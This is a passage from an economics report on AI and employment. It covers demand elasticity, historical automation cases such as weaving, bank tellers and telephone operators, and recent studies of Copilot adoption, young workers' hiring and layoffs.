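Some peers cannot leave for other work. The elasticity matters again for them, but it affects their pay instead of their jobs. Suppose all ninety translators without AI have to stay. Together the hundred translators produce 1,050 pages, and the price has to fall until clients want the extra 50. It falls by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 2 and by about 9 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. Everyone still has work, but the peers' daily pay drops from $200 to $195 or $181. If forty translators had AI instead of ten, their peers would lose 9 or 31 percent of their pay.

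Freelance platforms seem closer to this second situation. Hasan heard that logo prices were collapsing, and in Hui and colleagues' data, writers' earnings fell by more than the number of jobs they got. Employers seldom cut salaries, so firms are more likely to reduce the number of posts.

Workers without AI keep prices up only while customers need them. Television was an exception because one broadcast could reach every viewer, so local performers could not keep prices up. The argument is also weaker if AI-assisted workers offer something new. A client who would never have waited a week for a translation might pay $20 a page for same-day delivery, and that order would take no work from other translators.

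The argument also affects how to read hiring figures. A firm that has AI while its rivals do not can sell at the old price, make a larger profit and hire more staff as it wins their customers. Its workforce would grow even if total employment in the trade were falling.

### Cloth, steel and cars

Weaving is the classic case of demand growing faster than productivity. During the nineteenth century, power looms removed 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers increased, according to *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015). In the American cotton industry as a whole, output per hour rose nearly 30-fold over the century and consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so making the cloth took about three times as many hours of work.

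Some of the extra demand for cloth came from a larger and richer population, but Bessen thinks lower prices also mattered a great deal. Between 1810 and 2011, average income in the United States rose 30-fold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold and the price of cloth fell by a similar factor.

The growth in jobs did not last, because demand became less elastic as cloth got cheaper. Bessen explains this with an idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who noticed in 1844 that people value the same material differently for different uses. When stone is expensive, people buy it only for the uses they value most. When it gets cheaper, they also use it in place of brick or to pave roads. Similarly, a family will pay a lot for its first set of clothes but will buy curtains only if cloth is cheap. Once it has enough of both, a further price cut hardly changes how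 much cloth it buys.

Employment can rise and then fall as workers become more productive. Suppose the possible uses for a roll of cloth are worth anywhere from nothing to $40, spread evenly. At a price of $30, people buy cloth for a quarter of those uses. If output per worker rises by 50 percent and the price falls to $20, they buy it for half. Sales double, so employment grows by a third. If output per worker then doubles and the price falls to $10, they buy it for three quarters. Sales rise by only 50 percent, so employment falls back to where it started.

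Bessen estimated how the elasticity of demand changed in three American industries. The table lists his estimates and adds the change in employment that the employment rule implies for a 10 percent rise in output per worker at each date.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Effect on jobs | Late elasticity | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | +11% | 0.02 (1995) | −9% |
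| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | +27% | 0.16 (1982) | −8% |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | +73% | 0.15 (2007) | −8% |

Bessen calls these estimates very rough, but the direction is the same in all three. Productivity grew about half as fast in car making as in cotton, yet employment grew faster. This was because car buyers differed less in what they would pay, so a moderate price cut brought many of them into the market at once.

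In 1950, cotton and synthetic cloth makers in the United States employed about 350,000 production workers, and steelmakers employed about 550,000. By 2011, those numbers had fallen to 16,000 and 100,000. In Bessen's model, productivity growing faster than demand accounts for 71 percent of the job losses in textiles and 80 percent in steel. Imports and other causes account for the rest. These other causes mattered more in recent decades, when foreign competition closed many of the American clothing makers that had bought the cloth.

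Even when weaving jobs were multiplying, they did not necessarily go to people who had lost work. Steele and Cruz cite research by Acemoglu and Johnson on how factory owners replaced artisan weavers with less skilled workers, who ran power looms for half the pay. Demand for cloth was growing rapidly, but this did not protect the artisans, who worked in the same trade without the machine. Factory wages stagnated for decades and rose sharply late in the century, after training had become standard and mill owners came to value workers who could mind several looms.

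Bessen's model also assumes that no close substitute is getting cheaper at the same time. This was roughly true of cotton, whose rivals, wool and linen, improved slowly. But horse-drawn vehicles had to compete with cars, which were getting cheaper. American factories made 538,000 carriages, buggies and similar vehicles in 1914 and only 34,000 in 1921, and carriage makers could have done little to prevent this by becoming more efficient. An AI-assisted writer may be in a similar position if clients can get acceptable text from AI alone, because that text is getting cheaper along with the writer's work.

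### Bank tellers, bookkeepers and radiologists

Economists often cite bank tellers as workers who kept their jobs after machines took over some of their tasks. American banks had 60,000 cash machines in 1985 and 352,000 in 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife (2015), a blog that describes Bessen's data. The average city branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened 43 percent more of them in cities to compete for customers. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling financial products, especially to small businesses.

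In cities, 35 percent fewer tellers per branch and 43 percent more branches would reduce the total number of tellers by 7 percent, which is less encouraging than the story usually suggests. Cash machines were also only part of the reason for the new branches. The essayist David Oks notes, in a passage quoted on Hacker News, that deregulation allowed banks to open more of them.

The growth later reversed. The University of Michigan's Ford School puts the number of tellers at about 600,000 by 2010. Branches peaked that year at more than 90,000 and have since fallen by roughly 20,000, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond (2025). By 2025 there were about 335,000 tellers, and Arizona State University gives a projection of 304,000 for 2035. The sources may define tellers differently, but the fall is too large for that to explain it.

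Oks attributes the later decline in teller jobs to smartphones. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run and left tellers with work that customers wanted, but banking by phone gave customers less reason to visit a branch at all. Someone who studied tellers in 2005 would have had good evidence that automation didn't harm them, but would have been wrong to expect the same over the next twenty years.

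Accounting software affected clerks and accountants differently. Autor and Thompson found that employment of accounting clerks fell by about a third. A business needs only one set of books, so it doesn't buy more bookkeeping when the price falls. Accountants could use a spreadsheet to recalculate a budget in minutes, and managers who would once have asked for one forecast could ask for several. Demand for clerks' work was probably inelastic, and demand for accountants' advice more elastic. But a rise in the number of accountants would not have helped many clerks, because they usually lacked the qualifications for the job.

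Radiology has tested such predictions since 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. A year earlier, Bessen had written that computers could already diagnose breast cancer from X-rays at least as well as the average radiologist. American regulators have since approved more than 870 AI tools for radiology, according to *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, and these tools assist radiologists instead of replacing them. AI does the routine pattern recognition, which gives radiologists more time for difficult cases and talking to patients.

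It is hard to infer from radiology how much demand for scans responds to price. Insurers or governments pay for most scans, so patients would hardly notice if a reading became cheaper. Doctors may order more scans when the results come back sooner, but they also order more because the population is ageing. Radiology shows more clearly that AI can match people at one important task for years without taking over the job.

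### Telephone operators

More demand for phone calls could not preserve telephone operators' jobs, because a machine took over their main task completely. In the early twentieth century, an operator, usually a young woman, connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, installed mechanical switches in exchanges serving more than half of the country's network, and customers began to dial numbers themselves.

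Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared similar towns that switched to dial telephone service at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, switched in 1939. After a town switched, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent. About 2 percent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group telephone companies hired from, disappeared almost at once.

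Demand for telephone calls was growing quickly at the time, which was one reason for the switch. Each new subscriber might want to call any existing one, so a larger network needed more complicated switchboards and more operators for each call. Growth in demand would have protected the AI-assisted workers in the translators' example, but here it made it more worthwhile for AT&T to replace its operators.

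Women who were already operators bore most of the loss. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them to the next census, ten years later, using family trees from a genealogy website to follow those who had married and changed their names. Operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working if their town had switched. Former operators of any age who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than those of operators in other towns. Of 78 women in a 1933 government survey who had lost operator jobs in two cities, the telephone company had rehired 18 within a year and other employers had hired 33.

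Young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as before. Many became secretaries or worked in restaurants. Those aged 19 to 22 found jobs that paid about as well, while those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to end up in lower-paying ones, according to a Cato Institute summary of the research (2021). Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing towns and in places where the Great Depression had reduced overall demand for workers.

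Indirect displacement could instead affect newcomers, if firms keep their current staff but stop hiring. The young women of the 1930s did well because other employers wanted people with similar skills. A junior programmer or analyst might find fewer such employers if AI is reducing entry-level hiring in many fields at once.

Automation has rarely replaced an entire occupation. Bessen tracked the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census to 2010 and found that only one, lift operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation. Several others, such as boarding-house keeper, had disappeared because people no longer wanted the service.

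More demand can still help people after AI takes over whole jobs, if firms hire humans for some of the new positions. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulated a labour market with 300 people and 25 firms, in which AI systems applied for the same jobs as people and cost 30 percent less. The AI systems raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity of demand was 1.5, by 4.1 points when it was 2 and by almost nothing when it was 8. An elasticity above 1 was not enough to protect everyone, because AI took many of the positions that growth created.

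In the same simulation, AI that cost as much as a person raised unemployment by 9.2 points at an elasticity of 2, more than cheap AI did. Expensive AI gave firms little reason to expand, but it still filled many of their vacancies because, unlike people, it didn't need time to find and apply for jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry similarly about "so-so technologies". Fofanah invented the market's parameters and kept wages fixed, so the results illustrate a mechanism rather than forecast job losses from AI.

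### Software, law, translation and design

Bessen could estimate two centuries of demand for cloth, steel and cars partly because their output can be counted in yards, tons and vehicles. Software, legal advice and translation lack such well-established estimates, partly because their output is harder to measure. A line of code is a poor unit because a good programmer may solve a problem with fewer lines, and two contracts of the same length can differ greatly in value. Prices are also hard to track because firms often charge by the hour. If AI halves the time a contract takes, the client's bill may fall even if the hourly rate stays the same or rises.

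Even a good estimate of productivity is of little use for predicting employment without an estimate of the price elasticity of demand. If every engineer in the industry matched the 24 percent gain of Microsoft's early agent users and the price of software fell in proportion, employment would fall by 10 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 24 percent at an elasticity of 2. Salaries are only part of the cost of software, so the result would probably be somewhat worse for engineers in both cases.

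There is some indirect evidence that demand for services is more elastic than demand for manufactured goods. Bessen compared 227 American industries between 1984 and 2007, assuming that productivity grew faster where workers used computers more. In manufacturing, average computer use was associated with a loss of about 3 percent of jobs a year. In other industries, it was associated with about 1 percent faster job growth, although this link was weak. Some industries may also have bought more computers because they were growing, and an average over all services could hide trades in which demand was already satisfied.

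The case for elastic demand in software rests mainly on how much work is waiting to be done. Projects like the rewrites of Bun and Copilot are, in Bessen's terms, uses worth less than the old price but more than the new one. The freelance market is less encouraging, and Steele and Cruz cite a study by Demirci and colleagues in which postings for writing and programming jobs fell by about 21 percent between 2023 and 2025. That decline doesn't measure the elasticity of demand, because some clients who stopped posting jobs may have used AI to produce more code or text than before.

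Since the late 1990s, law firms have used electronic discovery software to search documents for lawsuits, a job paralegals and junior lawyers used to do by hand. In a passage quoted on the blog Afflictor, Bessen reports that the United States still added a quarter of a million lawyers and more than 50,000 paralegals and legal-support workers after 2000. But the number of emails and files to search was also rising quickly, so lawyers might have needed more help even if the software had not made searching cheaper.

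Lower prices would probably increase demand for some legal services more than others. Many tenants and small businesses go without a lawyer because they cannot afford one, and they could hire one if prices fell. A large company that already has lawyers check every contract has less reason to buy more. An AI-assisted lawyer who serves tenants might therefore take few clients from other lawyers, while one who serves large companies would mostly compete for existing work.

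The price elasticity of demand for a service may be a poor guide to demand for the workers who provide it. Translation is an example. People would like to read far more foreign text than anyone has ever paid to translate, so demand for translation could be very elastic. But a free machine translation is good enough for most of the text that becomes worth translating at a lower price. Steele and Cruz note that live translation software already stands in for human translators at public events. The amount of translation can multiply while people pay translators for fewer pages.

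New technology has created jobs in graphic design but has done little for most designers' pay. Desktop publishing reduced the number of typographers and increased the number of designers. Later, the internet and smartphones created work for people who could design websites and apps. Bessen found in 2015 that the median designer's wage had been stagnant for thirty years, while the top tenth earned six-figure salaries or high hourly rates. He thinks that the best designers taught themselves each new technology, and that most of the others remained print designers because schools and employers were slow to train them.

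AI may differ from the historical cases most in its speed. Bessen limited his predictions to ten or twenty years, because demand that is elastic today can become satisfied as prices fall. The cotton cloth industry took more than a century to go from adding jobs to losing them. If AI cut the cost of software by nine tenths within a few years, programming jobs could increase and then decline within one programmer's career, and someone who trained while jobs were growing might start looking for work after the decline had begun.

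## What employers who adopted AI have done

Economists do not yet know how much more software or legal advice customers would buy if it were cheaper, but payroll and hiring records show what employers have done since AI tools arrived. Few employers seem to have dismissed many people because of AI. It is harder to tell whether AI has led them to hire fewer young people, because interest rates rose and a hiring boom in technology ended in the same year that ChatGPT came out.

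### GitHub Copilot at 5,414 firms

Researchers can give AI to some workers and not others, but they cannot randomly choose which large companies buy it. Companies that buy AI early differ from the rest. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found that early buyers of GitHub Copilot were larger, employed more technical staff and had hired more people before Copilot went on sale to companies. If their hiring later diverged from other firms' hiring, AI might not be the cause.

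Raymond and Dillon got round this problem by using the way companies buy software. The firms in their study employ 38 percent of American programmers, and all of them already used GitHub to store and manage code before January 2023, when GitHub began selling Copilot to large organisations. In such firms, lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers have to vet a new tool before developers can install it. Getting them together takes time, but they already meet for scheduled reviews of the firm's GitHub contract, so a review is the easiest time to buy Copilot.

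GitHub and its customers had set the review dates before Copilot went on sale. If two similar banks have their reviews in February and November 2023, the first will probably get Copilot sooner, for reasons unrelated to how many programmers it plans to hire. The timing is close to random, so comparing the two banks' hiring is close to running an experiment. Raymond and Dillon used difference-in-differences to make this comparison across all the firms, between those that had reached a review and those still waiting for one.

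Reviews led firms to adopt Copilot sooner. In the months before a review, about 4 percent of firms without Copilot bought it each month, and this share jumped in the month of the review. A year later, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than they would have been without the review.

By then, reviewed firms were also hiring 7.6 percent fewer technical workers (people who build, test, secure or support software) than firms still waiting. This is an average over all reviewed firms, including many that didn't buy Copilot and many that would have bought it anyway. If only the firms that bought it because of the review changed their hiring, they must have changed it by about five times as much. Raymond and Dillon work in logarithms, in which the 7.6 percent fall is −0.079. Dividing by the 0.193 rise in adoption gives

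−0.079 / 0.193 = −0.41

which corresponds to a fall of 34 percent. The same calculation with quarterly data gives 29 percent, their main estimate.

The data behind the 29 percent figure are consistent with anything from a 61 percent fall to a 9 percent rise. The 7.6 percent fall rests on fewer assumptions. If reviews had no effect on hiring, a difference that large would appear by chance less than one time in twenty.

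The number of technical workers leaving did not detectably rise, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 12 percent. Total technical employment hardly changed either. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so hiring 7.6 percent fewer for a year would leave it with about 16 fewer technical workers, or 2 percent of its technical staff. A study that counted only employees could easily miss this drop in hiring. Firms also advertised 14 percent fewer technical jobs but left each advert up for about as long as before, which suggests that they wanted fewer people, not that they had trouble finding them.

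The fall was largest for junior software engineers. The table shows the estimates for firms that bought Copilot because of a review.

| Type of worker | Change in quarterly hiring |
|---|---|
| All technical workers | −29% |
| Junior software engineers | −40% |
| Experienced software engineers | −15% (could be no change) |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +24% (could be no change) |

To find out which jobs were most affected, Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read job descriptions from before Copilot and estimate how much of each job consisted of writing, testing and debugging code. The average was 47 percent for software engineers and 5 percent for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and products. Firms cut hiring of juniors for jobs with a lot of code. There was no clear drop in hiring of juniors for other technical jobs, or of experienced people for either kind of job.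 Before Copilot, 72 percent of junior technical hires went into the four roles with the most code. The estimates imply that Copilot reduced that share to 52 percent.

Novices gained most from AI in many trials, yet these firms hired fewer of them. Raymond and Dillon suggest that a junior's coding is easier to separate from the rest of the job. A manager can describe a small piece of code, hand it to someone and check it with little effort, whereas an experienced engineer's coding involves decisions about design and responsibility to other teams. Senior engineers may now use Copilot to write what they used to delegate, or the remaining juniors may do more of it themselves, but it is impossible to tell which from hiring figures.

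Firms became more selective when hiring experienced software engineers. On average, 1.3 more years had passed since the new hires finished their first degree than for previous recruits, and the new hires were 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold a graduate degree. Hiring from outside the firm fell by about 13 percent, while the number of posts filled by existing staff did not detectably change. People who already know a firm's software may be better at judging Copilot's suggestions.

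Contract reviews don't seem to affect hiring for other reasons, such as annual budget cuts. Reviews before Copilot existed had no detectable effect on hiring in the following two quarters. Firms also didn't hire fewer accountants after their 2023 reviews, which is evidence against a general hiring freeze. Firms with early reviews tended to be larger, because GitHub's sales staff had pursued the biggest customers early in the year, but adjusting for size and industry barely changes the results.

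The study covers only GitHub Copilot, and its data end in June 2025. Until then, Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions, so the results provide little evidence about agents that carry out long tasks. The firms are large and on average 47 years old, whereas a young company might use cheaper software development to expand. Raymond and Dillon did not measure pay. Managers may have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do, in which case they could reverse the cuts if it falls short. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

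The estimates measure effects at individual firms, not across the whole economy. A graduate rejected by a multinational may find a job at a smaller company. But if firms with Copilot take customers from their rivals, the rivals may cut jobs too, and the estimates would then understate the total loss.

Hosseini and Lichtinger's earlier study, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), also found that firms adopting AI took on fewer juniors. It used American résumés and job adverts, and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people with generative AI skills. This is a weaker measure than GitHub's sales records, because a firm can give everyone a chatbot without advertising for a specialist. Firms that advertise for such people may also have already been hiring differently from other firms. Still, because the study agrees with the Copilot study, it is less likely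 that either result comes only from an unusual sample.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, study a much wider range of occupations, but cannot see which firms use AI. Their records come from ADP, a payroll company, and cover 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. The August 2026 revision includes data up to June 2026. They divide occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and track how many people of each age work in each group.

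Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by 10 percent in the other three. If employment in the more exposed jobs had kept pace with the less exposed jobs, there would have been 110 young workers in them for every 100 at the start. There were 89, a shortfall of 19 percent. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

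Experienced workers in exposed jobs had no comparable shortfall. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent in the sample as a whole, so there is no sign of widespread job loss. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a Dallas Federal Reserve analysis, also found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers.

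The shortfall came from reduced hiring, as at the firms that bought Copilot. The rate at which young people left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in less exposed ones, but the rate at which firms hired them fell further. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a study of unemployment insurance claims in California that suggests higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

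The losses also depended on how people use AI. Anthropic has classified conversations with Claude by whether users hand a task over to it or work on the task with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the first "automation" and the second "complementary usage". They compared occupations while accounting for both kinds of use and for each occupation's overall use of Claude. When an occupation's automation share was one standard deviation higher, employment growth among people aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower. More complementary use had no clear association with employment in this age group, but was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. These categories do not match direct and indirect displacement, because a senior employee who hands a junior's task to Claude would count as automating it.

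Base pay followed much the same trend in jobs more and less exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on bonuses or shares, which can be a large part of pay in well-paid exposed occupations. Employers may also be slow to change salaries, even when they want fewer workers.

Some young people have earned less even though the salary for a given job hasn't changed. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), finds that new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees were 5 percentage points less likely to be employed at first and earned 13 percent less. They earned less partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. If a computer science graduate takes a job in a shop, average pay for programmers doesn't change, but the graduate earns much less than a programmer would.

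*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a white paper from the investment firm Apollo, reaches the opposite conclusion about how employers adjust. It estimates that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent after 2023 in the occupations where people use Claude most, with no detectable effect on employment. The fall was largest among service workers and the lowest paid, and there was no significant effect on top earners. The paper doesn't separate young workers from older ones, so it could miss the losses in the ADP data, and other changes in low-paid work could explain part of the slower wage growth.

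Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as early descriptive facts, not as proof that AI caused the losses. They tested several other explanations by comparing the most and least exposed groups of occupations at firms with records back to 2018. The table shows how much lower employment growth was for people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed group.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth |
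|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points (could be zero) |

Controlling for education halves the gap, which has two possible explanations. The pandemic may have harmed recent graduates' education, and employers may have become less willing to hire them regardless of what AI can do. Alternatively, AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. Education would then be part of how AI affects jobs, and researchers shouldn't control for it.

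The gap in young people's employment between exposed and other jobs was also changing before ChatGPT. Their employment rose faster in exposed jobs early in the pandemic, then fell back, and by November 2022 the gap had returned to roughly its level of 2018 and 2019. If the end of the pandemic boom were the only cause, the gap should have stopped changing then, but young people's employment in exposed jobs kept falling behind for more than three years.

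ADP's customers may also be unusual. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points, and possibly zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, with gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ most on education, health and public administration. The evidence of a large loss for young people is therefore much stronger for office-based industries than for the whole economy.

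### Studies that find little or no effect

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found almost no effect of AI chatbots on jobs or pay in Denmark. They surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers. The latest round, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, which let the researchers compare chatbot users with similar non-users.

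In Denmark, two years after the release of ChatGPT, using chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the data rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or said they saved a lot of time. Total employment and hiring of young workers changed no differently in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than in other workplaces. Employment of young people in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but firms that adopted chatbots did not cause the fall.

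In the Danish survey, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17 percent of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. These answers support the view that employers use freed time for other work, at least when the savings are small. Even at workplaces that encouraged chatbots and provided tools and training, only 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day.

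Even where Danish employers did not promote chatbots, around 40 percent of workers had tried them at work. If chatbots reduced hiring at both kinds of workplace, comparing them would understate the effect. Employers also chose whether to promote chatbots, and the study had nothing like the Copilot firms' contract reviews to make that choice close to random.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks at the whole American economy. Its first report, which Brookings described in 2025, found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. An analysis from October 14, 2026 again found no connection between the lab's measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

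In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for an effect of AI in the summer of 2026, when unemployment among new graduates should have been easiest to detect. They found no significant rise in unemployment compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without a degree. A broader unemployment rate, which included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking, was almost two percentage points higher than the standard rate, but it had not risen significantly either.

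A Brookings review describes the evidence on AI's current effects as inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups as premature. The Copilot study has since made that assessment harder to defend for junior programmers at large firms. It is still fair for most other occupations, where nobody has found a comparable case of AI being adopted at near-random times.

### Changing jobs and shrinking payrolls

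Employers can respond to AI by changing what a job involves as well as by hiring fewer people. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Wang, Wei and Wang analysed 9.4 million American job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. They used AI models to list the tasks in each advert and judge how many of them generative AI could speed up substantially. This gives each advert its own score for exposure to AI, whereas most studies give every job in an occupation the same score.

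The average exposure of advertised jobs to AI rose until early 2022, fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. Average exposure falls if, for example, a publisher changes the mix of jobs by advertising for fewer copywriters and more event managers. It also falls if the publisher keeps advertising for copywriters but asks them to spend more time interviewing people and less time drafting. From the third quarter of 2023, changes in the mix of jobs accounted for 52 percent of the decline in exposure, changes in the tasks within similar jobs accounted for 39.5 percent, and the two happening together accounted for the rest.

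For senior jobs, 71 percent of the change came from employers advertising a different mix of jobs. For junior jobs, employers changed both the mix and the tasks, so a graduate's entry-level job may involve different work than it would have a few years ago. However, the analysis does not explain why the adverts changed. Employers might have advertised fewer jobs exposed to AI because of higher interest rates. Adverts also do not always describe the work people end up doing.

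The investment bank Goldman Sachs has found that output per worker is rising fast in a few American industries that use a lot of AI, while their payrolls shrink, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026). This would happen if AI made workers more productive and customers didn't buy enough extra output to keep them all employed. It could also happen without AI. If a firm hired 100 people during a boom but needed only 95, letting five go would raise output per worker by about 5 percent.

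Goldman's August report said the effects on hiring were limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that an October memo said the effects had spread beyond technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services. Companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, but for only about 1,200 in October. Some companies may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares the total with 319,000 new jobs building data centres, though few laid-off designers or marketers are likely to take those.

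Layoffs could increase in a recession. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved layoffs from automation for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Goldman expects the current market, in which firms hire and fire few people, to last another year. Some sceptics doubt that layoffs will follow, because they think managers keep staff for reasons that have little to do with output (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). If Briggs is right, the lack of layoffs at firms that bought Copilot reflects the state of the economy as well as what AI can do.

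### Why the studies disagree

Some of the studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A 29 percent fall in hiring at firms that bought Copilot is compatible with almost no change in their total staff after a year. Junior programmers are a small part of the national workforce, and those who take other jobs don't count as unemployed, so the Budget Lab could find no effect on unemployment even if young programmers had lost many openings.

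Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, an analysis for the Cleveland Federal Reserve, shows that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among young people. Workers in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not leaving or losing jobs faster. This fits the fall in hiring found by Raymond and Dillon and by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

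Older workers in exposed occupations also seem to have trouble finding new jobs. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), a Richmond Federal Reserve analysis, finds that the chances of finding work have fallen most for unemployed people with stable work histories. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's finding that displaced workers aged 35 and over were taking about five weeks longer to find a job. The payroll data could miss this because people who keep their jobs far outnumber those looking for one.

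#### Exposure and actual use

Exposure scores show which jobs AI could affect, but not which employers use it. When programmers have high scores, estimates based on those scores also include the effects of everything else that happened to programmers after 2022. In Danish records, young people's employment fell in exposed occupations, but workplaces that adopted AI did no worse than the others, so attributing the fall to AI could be a mistake.

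Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can also mislead, because firms choose whether to adopt it. Raymond and Dillon applied two common methods of making this comparison to their own data. The table compares the results with those from the contract reviews.

| Comparison | Technical hiring | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Around the date each firm bought Copilot | −5.1% | +1.8% |
| Eventual buyers and firms that never bought, before and after ChatGPT | −10.1% | +6.7% |
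| Firms a year after a review and firms still waiting | −7.6% | −1.6% (could be no change) |

Firms that later bought Copilot had hired unusually fast in 2021. Their hiring then had further to fall, but they kept most of the people they had hired. With either of the common methods, a researcher might therefore conclude from hiring that AI destroys jobs, or from staff numbers that it creates them, when both results reflect the end of the hiring boom. Other studies that compare adopters with non-adopters may have the same flaw.

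Comparisons between firms can also miss job losses at rival firms, because firms that adopt AI may hire as they win their rivals' customers. The Danish results do not rule this out, since they compare workplaces that adopted AI with those that did not. These losses would be hard to detect without data on which firms won and lost customers.

#### Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom

Technology firms hired heavily in 2021, when borrowing was cheap. At the firms in the Copilot study, monthly technical hires rose that year from 2.5 to 3.0 percent of technical staff. Hiring began to fall in March 2022, as the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates. Companies could not buy Copilot until ten months later. A 2022 change in American tax law also made software development more expensive, because companies could no longer deduct its costs immediately.

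Hiring also fell at firms that never bought Copilot, from 2.7 percent of staff a month in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. Across the whole sample, the average firm made 55.3 technical hires a quarter in 2022 and 39.2 in 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot would explain about half of this fall if it had the same effect on every firm that bought it as on those that bought it because of a review, and 10 or 19 percent under more cautious assumptions. At least half of the fall, and perhaps nine tenths, therefore had other causes, which may include other AI tools.

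Interest rates are a less convincing explanation for the losses among young workers in the ADP data. Occupations exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others, such as those in construction, and the losses kept growing after rates peaked. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this sensitivity using episodes before 2020 that mostly affected goods-producing industries, so they may understate how much higher rates hurt software firms.

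Young people suffer more than others when hiring slows for any reason, because more of them are looking for a first job. William Rodgers and Alice Kassens of the St. Louis Federal Reserve emphasise this, according to CIO Dive. The share of 18- to 24-year-olds in work fell by more than two percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, while older workers' employment was largely stable. Rodgers and Kassens think AI has contributed, but only in a narrow way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI also appears in occupations that don't require a degree, where young people rely on new openings to a more similar degree whether or not their jobs are exposed.

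Estimates of AI's contribution to weaker hiring vary, but few researchers think it is the only cause. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, find that workers in occupations less exposed to AI account for roughly half of the fall since mid-2023 in the rate at which unemployed Americans find jobs. They call AI exposure an important factor but not the dominant one.

Remote work is another possible explanation, since new employees may be harder to train when nobody is in the office. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that controlling for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as possible to the ADP data and still found a link. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts instead of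 payroll records.

#### Countries and dates

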